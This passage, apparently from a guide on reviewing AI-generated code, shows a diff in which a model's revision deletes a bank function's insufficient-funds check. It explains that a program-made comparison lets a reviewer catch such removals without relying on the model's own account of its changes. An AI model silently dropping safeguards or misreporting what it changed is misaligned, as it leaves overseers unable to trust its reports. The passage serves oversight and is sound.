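     amount = int(amount)
-    if amount >= balance:
-        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
     return balance - amount
```

A program can produce this comparison without relying on the model's account of its own changes. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the bank still needs the two deleted lines. A comparison won't reveal faults that every version shares. It is also much less useful when the model rewrites everything, since a real loss is hard to find among hundreds of harmless changes. In that case, the reviewer can ask the model to list every fact, limit and safeguard it removed or weakened, and then check the list against the first draft.
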